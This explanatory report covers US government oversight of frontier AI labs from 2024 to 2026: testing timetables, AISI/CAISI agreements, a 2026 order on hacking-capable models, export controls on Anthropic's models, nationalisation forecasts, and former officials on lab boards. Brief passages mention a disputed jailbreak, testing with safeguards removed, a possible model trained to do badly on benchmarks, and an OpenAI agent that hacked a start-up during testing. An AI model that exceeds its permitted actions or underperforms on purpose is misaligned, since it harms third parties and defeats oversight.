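| NSA | Build the capability for rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to build a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
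| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| AISI and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual reports | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, had the strongest case for testing models itself. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb would work, a tester has to know the right answer, which is usually secret by law, so a lab's own staff could not safely check it.

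The Biden administration wanted the nuclear testers to examine models as the developer supplied them and, where appropriate, after extra training to bring out hidden abilities. It also wanted technical and legal arrangements for quickly moving a company's model into a secure government facility.

Classified tests related to biological weapons had a slower timetable. The agencies had to produce only a plan for them by May 2025, and the Energy Department had to set up a pilot project by July. AISI's voluntary tests would cover biological weapons from the start.

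Every date in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so he was relying on his successor to finish the work. AISI was furthest ahead, having tested o1 in December. If the Claude test also counts, AISI had reached its target of two models before Biden left.

NSM-25 kept safety testing separate from buying. An agency that wanted to use a model had to decide for itself whether the model was suitable, and AISI had no part in that decision. The Pentagon could therefore examine Claude as a customer, regardless of AISI's assessment.

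### Who would hear about a danger?

If the NSA found that a new model could break into a power company's network, NSM-25 required it to share the result with AISI within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. AISI would then tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. AISI would also share the findings of its own tests with the president's national security adviser and other agencies.

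With AISI as the main contact, a lab would not have to reconcile separate warnings from several agencies. But the 30-day limit was rather loose, since a company might release a model within days of the test.

The annual reports to the president would also go through the national security adviser. In them, AISI had to summarise its findings and say whether the developers needed to fix anything and whether the fixes had worked. Both AISI and the Energy Department had to assess their own testing methods.

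The developer in this example could still release the model immediately after receiving the NSA's warning. AISI could report a danger but had no power to delay a release or require a fix, and the memorandum did not give the NSA that power either. Even the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

### Did Biden make protecting the labs a top intelligence priority?

NSM-25 also dealt with foreign espionage. Biden gave his National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, 90 days to review the president's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign threats to the American AI and chip industries. The intelligence office also had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt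 or compromise them.

The published memorandum orders only a review of intelligence collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector, with recommendations due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet released the same day as the memorandum, describes that collection as already "a top-tier intelligence priority" because of the memorandum, and some summaries repeat the claim.

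The fact sheet could still be accurate, because the classified annex that Biden attached to NSM-25 might have set the priority directly. The public text reveals only that the annex covers further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

"Collection" means gathering intelligence, here on foreign operations against American companies, so the sentence is not evidence that Biden told the agencies to spy on the labs.

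Biden also ordered the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect decisions about declassifying documents, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted and anonymised data. An official who blacks out a name today has to consider what someone could use a later model to work out from the rest of the page.

### Was voluntary access enough?

The best argument for voluntary access is speed. Congress had passed no law requiring labs to submit their models for testing, and the agreements did not need one. AISI finished a test less than two months after the agreements were announced. A bill could have taken years, and Congress would have had to define dangerous abilities before anyone knew how to measure them.

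Trust also matters, because testers need the developer's help as well as a copy of the model. The developer can explain how it trained the model, remove the safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them, and help when a test fails for technical reasons. A company that is legally forced to hand over a model may provide only what the law requires.

A company can withdraw from testing when cooperation becomes inconvenient. It can also give testers an early version of the model, or the final version so late that they have little time to test it. The testers depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to test the current one less strictly.

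Competition makes this worse. A lab that delays a release to fix a problem the testers found may lose customers to a rival that never asked for a test, even if the rival's model is more dangerous.

Voluntary access was a good way for officials to learn how to test models in 2024, when the leading labs were willing and the models were not very dangerous. But it is a poor safeguard when the government thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees. Congress could have passed a law giving officials a narrow power for such disputes and leaving the rest of the testing voluntary, but it did not. Sam Altman later told Axios that he had expected Congress to act after he testified in 2023.

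### From AISI to CAISI

The Trump administration kept voluntary testing after renaming AISI as CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. Meta was the main company missing from these five.

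By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover tests after release, and NIST did not announce how many of the evaluations took place before release. The total is still a large increase on the two joint tests of 2024.

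The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This saves time, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses when its safeguards block questions about them. Experts from other agencies could join the evaluations and give feedback through a task force that CAISI runs.

The public sometimes learned of this testing from the companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed on LinkedIn that the company had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI quietly gave US government early access to its powerful GPT-5.5 model*.

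### The 2026 order on early access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up another voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that spring because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

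The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, describes the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
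3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose partners for early access, so that they can find and repair flaws in important systems.

The fourth step sets a maximum of 30 days, so a company that gave officials two days would still be within the terms. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Press reports often shorten this step to "30 days before release", which omits both details.

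David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft a "game changer" because labs could take part without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He is right that three months would have been a long wait for labs that release new models every few months. But if testers find a serious flaw on day 29, the developer still has to either delay the release or release the model with the flaw.

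In NSM-25, Biden gave the lead role to a civilian scientific institute and told the NSA to support it. Under Trump's order, the NSA's director sets the threshold, and NIST is one of several bodies the lead agencies consult. The NSA knows more about real cyberattacks than NIST does, but it also spies on foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to exploit a flaw that a model finds rather than have it repaired. The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate repairs.

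It is also narrower, because the new benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify. CAISI's agreements can still cover other dangers.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was fairly positive about the order. Brianna Rosen, its research director for frontier security, saw the benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as important steps towards managing the risks systematically.

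Giving the government a model creates another place where a spy could steal it. The order therefore makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats. The NSA has lost hacking tools in the past, so a lab would have good reason to ask about these rules before sending a model.

### How voluntary is it?

Trump's order rules out compulsory licensing, but *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a lawyer's analysis on Mondaq, suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That seems plausible for companies that also want federal contracts. In the same month, before the process existed, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI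 to limit its next model release*).

Informal pressure gives the government some of the power that a law would, but without a law's protections. A statute can set out what officials may demand and let a company challenge those demands in court. A company that gives in to pressure may never find out what officials could legally require, and one that has already fallen out with the administration, as Anthropic had, may reasonably worry about unequal treatment.

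The White House's secrecy about its framework for testing AI models adds to this problem. Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

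Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do badly on them. The case seems weaker for keeping the rules of the process secret, such as how long testers get and whether a company can dispute the result. A start-up that expects to build a covered model in a year would want to know those rules now.

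### What became of NSM-25?

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not automatically cancel NSM-25, which was a separate directive. His 2026 order doesn't repeal or mention NSM-25, so it doesn't settle whether the memorandum is still in force.

Much of Biden's testing plan survived in practice. CAISI remained the labs' main contact, and voluntary tests before release became more common. The labs' agreements now provide for classified testing, and specialists from other agencies take part. The annual reports are harder to trace because Biden ordered AISI and the Energy Department to send them to the president, not publish them.

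### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an early trial of the new process. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model had met OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By comparison, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed most of its hacking challenges in 2024.

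Altman confirmed shortly before the release that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the review a "productive process" and said that it was voluntary but that "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). OpenAI began a phased release on 3 September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

OpenAI did not need officials' approval to release Astra, so the release doesn't show that they considered it safe. Axios did not report which agency tested the model, how long it had or what it found. Based on OpenAI's description, Astra very probably met the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model, but that threshold is classified.

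## Did the US government plan to take control of the labs, and could it?

No public evidence shows that the US government planned to take over the frontier labs in 2024. A former OpenAI researcher predicted that it would, and a commission that advises Congress recommended a crash programme to build AGI, but neither made government policy. President Biden's policy, set out in NSM-25, was for agencies to work with private labs and test their models with the companies' consent. It is harder to say whether the government could take control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made a company switch off its two best models, although the government owned no part of the company.

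### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI within a few years and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, soon after. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option.

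He compared the situation to early 2020, when few people took COVID-19 seriously, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending. He thought officials would change their minds about AI just as abruptly, perhaps after a model helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked a critical system by itself.

Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to confiscate the companies. The Pentagon might work with the labs as it does with Boeing, or the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. In his scenario, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred top researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

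Security was one of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main reasons. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. RAND's researchers also thought the strongest protections would probably need help from the national security agencies, but a lab can accept such help without becoming part of a government project. Harris and Harris, who shared Aschenbrenner's fears about espionage, conceded that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

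### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published 32 recommendations. The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) uses a far more demanding definition of AGI than most, requiring AI to match or exceed people in every area of thought and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

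The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which The Decoder says indicates the highest national priority. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before less urgent ones. These measures would have given private companies a great deal of public money and first claim on scarce parts. Despite the dramatic name, the published measures did not include seizing a lab.

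The commissioners cited rankings of language models as evidence that China was catching up. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* reports that four American models led the charts in April 2024, but that by June only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were at the top, followed by five models from companies backed by China. The rankings are decent evidence that Chinese companies were building good models, but not that Beijing was racing to build AGI, which its published plans do not establish either. A ranking that changes this much in two months is also a weak basis for a programme that would last years.

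Congress did not have to follow the advice. In February 2025, Axios (2025) still described the project as something the commission wanted from lawmakers.

### Would a national project make things safer?

Critics of a national project worry that if the United States announced a race to AGI, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to start their own programme. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this could happen even without an announcement, because Beijing may see every link between a lab and the US government as part of a plan to contain China. Both governments would then tighten their ties to their labs.

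Aschenbrenner expected China to launch a formidable AGI effort whatever the United States did. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to have time to make the technology safe. It could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves, as it had once offered help with civilian nuclear power. But if China had no crash programme, an American one could provoke a race. Chinese leaders might also distrust an offer from a rival that had just gained a decisive advantage.

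The project would also give a few people enormous power. Aschenbrenner replied that private development is worse in this respect, because a chief executive could command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

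This is a good argument against giving one chief executive sole control of superintelligence, but a weaker one for merging the labs, since several competing companies at least limit one another. Aschenbrenner also points out that an executive who wanted to seize power would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president might not need generals' cooperation for the same reason, which weakens one of the restraints Aschenbrenner relies on.

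The most practical objection is that the people who know how to build frontier models work for companies. A government project could lose many of them through lower pay, slow procurement, or rules that exclude foreigners. Aschenbrenner answered that companies would still do much of the work, as Boeing did when it built the B-29 bomber during the Second World War. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent, but said he trusted start-ups with superintelligence even less.

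### Control without ownership

A rival forecast, "soft nationalization", is that the government would gain control through many separate powers, such as reporting rules, contracts and limits on who may use a model, without changing who owns the companies. Officials would take over the companies only if these powers failed.

The government would face legal and practical obstacles to taking control of the labs. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The government also has to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth more than \$900 billion at its latest valuation in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Google's lab is closely integrated with the rest of Google,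 so separating it would be a huge job.

The Cairo Review essay predicts that government control will grow in stages. Officials would first seek to learn what the labs are doing, then gain a say over risky releases, and later bring some of their work into classified facilities. A crisis could speed this up, for example if China made a breakthrough or the armed forces came to depend on a model that its developer could restrict.

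These are four of the main powers the government could use:

| Power | What it can make a lab do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Report on its models and computing clusters; fill priority government orders first | Does not transfer ownership; its power to force a lab to change a model is doubtful |
| Export controls | Obtain a licence before sending controlled technology abroad or releasing it to foreigners in the US | May not cover ordinary use of a model over the internet; cannot make a lab give the government a model |
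| Purchasing conditions | Accept an agency's terms if it wants the contract | The lab can refuse and sell to other customers |
| Security clearances | Accept vetting and secure workplaces if its staff need government secrets | Do not normally apply to purely commercial work |

Biden used the Defense Production Act only to collect information from the labs. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits, but he declared the company a supply chain risk instead. It would probably be easier for officials to demand that a lab fill their orders for an existing product first than to demand a different product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, so removing all its limits might require new training as well as a new contract.

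Purchasing conditions put the most pressure on labs that depend on government customers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business, but it lost defence work, including work through other contractors. A smaller company might have had to accept the terms.

Security clearances give the government influence over a lab's staff rather than its product. Aschenbrenner expected AGI researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. An agency can demand some of this from people who want access to its secrets, but it can't normally classify research that a company did for itself without government information. A lab could therefore avoid most of these rules by giving up classified work, although that becomes harder as the work grows.

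### How did export controls shut down Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic test these safeguards in the weeks before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

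Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

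Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave few details. The immediate cause was apparently a jailbreak that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had reported to the government. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

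Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much less serious. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It also said the technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

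Outsiders can't fully settle this dispute without seeing the government's evidence. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, it is hard to see why only Anthropic's models needed a licence. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon made the unequal treatment look worse, especially when Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

### Is using a model an export?

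Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The first was a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, which fits badly with an order covering every foreigner. The second was a power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress had provided for such controls in 2018, but an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

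Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives the technology in this sense. An ordinary user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code.

The department's past rules favour Anthropic here. It had treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been less necessary if they already covered it.

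The government still has two arguments worth considering. First, a foreign lab could use distillation to copy some of Fable's abilities from its answers, so access might give away part of the technology. Second, some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build a restricted hacking tool. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible at first sight. But both arguments would better support restricting mass questioning or dangerous answers than banning every foreign user.

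In January 2025, Biden's officials created a simpler legal basis for controlling model weights by adding some of them to the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May.

On 23 June 2026 the American company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to cancel the order on Fable and Mythos (The Next Web, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos and let Anthropic's foreign employees resume work on it, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

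Lutnick wrote in the letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The last promise may matter most because it gives officials a role in releases that the original order did not cover.

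The government got these promises without having to prove that its order was lawful. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, and a court would have needed time to rule on the order. A legally doubtful order can therefore be very effective for a few weeks, which is a long time for a company whose rivals are still selling their models.

Anthropic supported some government control, saying officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process. Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing in Executive Order 14409 only ten days before Lutnick demanded a licence.

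### The release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were under export controls, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI agreed but said it did not think this should become the "long-term default". Altman was happy with safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

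OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after saying the government had given it a green light. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what OpenAI had changed.

Published accounts describe a request, not a legal order. OpenAI could probably have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so the word "voluntary" is rather misleading. The request also left OpenAI's customers with no formal decision to challenge if officials kept them off the approved list.

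### Would the government become a shareholder?

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI hoped that other labs would do the same. The company presented the idea as a way to share AI's profits with the public, perhaps through investment accounts for American households. Some investors thought it was mainly meant to win favour with the administration.

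The government had acquired 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act. That law funds chip factories, so a similar deal with an AI lab would probably need a new act of Congress. On 9 July Altman said there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports about OpenAI.

A 5% stake would not normally give the government control of the company, but the government would then have a financial interest in a company whose models it also had to judge. The public's shares might lose value if officials delayed a dangerous release and gain value if they restricted a rival.

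### Which forecast has done better?

Soft nationalization fits the events up to July 2026 better. The government gained earlier access to models and more influence over their release, but private investors still owned the labs. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by 21 May there had been no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies to build AGI together. Many of Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology had been much more accurate. He dated the government project to 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

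The comparison is also slightly unfair to Aschenbrenner, because his predictions were more specific. The forecast of soft nationalization is hard to disprove, since almost any new rule or contract counts towards it. The two forecasts also overlap, as his version with private contractors resembles the later stages in the Cairo Review essay. A merger of the leading labs at a secure government site would clearly favour his forecast, but another dispute over a single model would not.

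Some lawmakers wanted to replace improvised pressure with a legal power. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could order frontier labs to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion piece in CyberScoop objects that such switches would not solve the problem so simply. They also would not affect a copy of the weights that someone had already stolen.

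## Which former intelligence and defence officials joined AI companies, and in what roles?

Governments and labs also influence each other through the people they hire. The best-known former official to join a frontier lab before 2025 was Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general and former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. On a strict count, he was the only former intelligence or defence official among the 23 directors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at the end of 2024. More former officials followed in 2025 and 2026, mostly as trustees, advisers and employees.

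### From the NSA to OpenAI

In 2018, President Trump picked Nakasone to run both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military organisation for hacking and network defence. Nakasone was then leading the Army's branch of Cyber Command. President Biden kept him in both posts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

Nakasone took over an NSA with low morale after a series of major security breaches, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA usher in Haugh as new chief* (2024). At Cyber Command he introduced "persistent engagement", in which American hackers constantly confront foreign ones instead of waiting for an attack. At the NSA he set up a Cybersecurity Directorate and a centre where the agency's specialists share information about threats with almost 1,000 companies, so he had already spent years helping private companies defend themselves.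 The AI Security Center, which he announced in 2023, is part of that centre.

Nakasone handed over both posts on 2 February 2024, and OpenAI announced his appointment to its board on 13 June. By then he was also the founding director of a national defence institute at Vanderbilt University, a research professor there and an adviser to its chancellor, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

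OpenAI was still rebuilding its board after November 2023, when the previous directors fired Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of them left. Nakasone also joined the new Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created in late May after several leaders of an earlier safety team quit. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's structure, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee has since used a power to delay model releases.

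OpenAI (2024) said it chose him mainly to help protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and to help it understand how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement does not mention government contracts, although OpenAI had relaxed its ban on military work five months earlier. A director who knew the security agencies well would presumably also help with such contracts.

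### Was Edward Snowden right to object?

After OpenAI appointed a former NSA director to its board, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked details of the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, told people never to trust the company or its products. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes him calling the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board.

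He did not say why, but he presumably feared that the NSA would gain access to what people type into ChatGPT. Nakasone's record gave critics some grounds for concern. DailyAI's *OpenAI appoints former NSA head Paul Nakasone to its board* (2024) points out that as NSA director, Nakasone wrote a newspaper article supporting the renewal of Section 702. That law lets the NSA obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target, including messages they exchange with Americans.

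But the NSA doesn't need a sympathetic director to use Section 702, because the law already lets the government compel companies to help. Directors also don't ordinarily have a reason to read customers' conversations. The objection is stronger if it concerns how OpenAI would respond to government demands, because a board that includes a supporter of these surveillance powers might be less inclined to resist a demand in court. Outsiders would probably never learn about the board's discussion.

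Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" for OpenAI in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). He cited Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and competition with China. Warner's committee oversaw the NSA, so he knew Nakasone's work well, but he was hardly neutral about whether a former NSA chief should join an AI company.

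OpenAI needed help with security, given the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system and the gaps RAND had found at frontier labs. That need is enough to explain the appointment without a secret surveillance plan, though it doesn't rule out other motives.

Nakasone's experience was less relevant to Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. Leike had helped lead the company's long-term safety work. Expertise in protecting a model from theft does not qualify someone to judge whether the model will do what its developers intend. In an online discussion, *OpenAI appoints Retired U.S. Army General Paul M. Nakasone*, one commenter welcomed the attention to security but worried that OpenAI kept adding distinguished directors with no technical knowledge of AI. If engineers disagreed about whether a system was safe, these directors would have to decide whom to trust. Kolter, a professor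 of machine learning, joined the board that August, which partly answered the objection.

### Who else joined?

These are the most prominent cases, including Nakasone's:

| Person | Former government work | Company and role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Alexander | NSA director, 2005–2014; head of Cyber Command, 2010–2014 | Amazon: director | September 2020 to May 2026 |
| Will Hurd | CIA officer, 2000–2009; congressman, 2015–2021 | OpenAI: director | May 2021 to June 2023 |
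| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency | Anthropic: trustee | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Nakasone | NSA director and head of Cyber Command, 2018–2024 | OpenAI: director | Since June 2024 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term | Meta: director, then president and vice chairman | Director April to December 2025; executive since January 2026 |
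| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department and Congress; Defense Policy Board | Anthropic: trustee | Since June 2025 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Anthropic: adviser | Since August 2025 |

Alexander's appointment to Amazon's board caused a similar argument four years before Nakasone's appointment. Snowden called him "personally responsible" for unlawful mass surveillance, according to Common Dreams' *Former NSA Chief Keith Alexander--Who Lied About Mass Surveillance--Joins Amazon's Board*. GovConWire's *Former NSA Chief Keith Alexander Named to Amazon Board* (2020) reported that Amazon cited his public policy experience and said his role would not overlap with managing its cloud business, which sells to the government. When he joined the board, Alexander had been out of the NSA for more than six years and had founded a cybersecurity company. He later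 chaired the board's security committee, and GeekWire reported in 2026 that he would not stand for re-election that May.

His appointment is only loosely related to frontier AI. Amazon chose him more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the company's main link to frontier AI by the end of 2024 was its investment in Anthropic.

Hurd joined OpenAI when it was still a fairly obscure research company. OpenAI (2021) said it needed expertise in public policy and emphasised that he had co-written legislation for a national AI strategy. He had also served on the House Intelligence Committee, according to a biography by Personal AI, whose board he later joined.

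While on OpenAI's board, Hurd received a briefing about the system that became GPT-4. He later wrote that it "freaked" him "out", which had happened only once before in his more than two decades of national security work. The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board* reports that he saw GPT-4 as a first step towards AGI and wanted developers of powerful models to get a government permit before releasing them.

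This is one of the few published reactions by someone with an intelligence background to an early version of GPT-4. But Hurd had left government by then, and directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, so it does not show that any agency knew what he knew. He left the board to run for president about five months before it fired Altman.

Matheny, Anthropic's first trustee with an intelligence background, did not stay long either. He ran RAND, which advises governments on AI, and stepped down as a trustee to avoid potential conflicts with its policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The other trustees chose Fontaine in 2025, although he also runs an organisation that works on AI policy, the Center for a New American Security.

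Powell McCormick appealed to Meta partly for her government experience and partly for her 16 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She left Meta's board after eight months and soon returned as an executive. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Trump Ally Powell McCormick to Drive AI Buildout* (2026) describes her job as working with governments and investors on AI. Fortune's *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick* (2026) adds that she helps lead the division building Meta's data centres.

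### What can each of these people do?

Someone who "joins" a company may get a vote on who runs it or simply an invitation to give advice:

| Role | Main power | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Votes on major decisions and, with the rest of the board, chooses or removes the chief executive | Act in the interests of the company, or of its mission if it is a non-profit |
| Anthropic trustee | Helps to choose and remove some of the company's directors | Make Anthropic balance investors' interests with the public benefit |
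| Adviser | Offers opinions that the company may ignore | Mostly set by an agreement with the company |
| Employee | Carries out or manages daily work, such as negotiating a contract | Follow managers' lawful instructions |

Directors have the most formal power, but they exercise it as a group, so Nakasone could not approve a model or sign a Pentagon contract by himself. His duties also differed from Alexander's, because Amazon's shareholders elect its directors, whereas OpenAI's board in 2024 belonged to a non-profit that also governed the business. OpenAI restructured in 2025, and its *Our structure* lists Nakasone as a director of the non-profit foundation that appoints the company's board.

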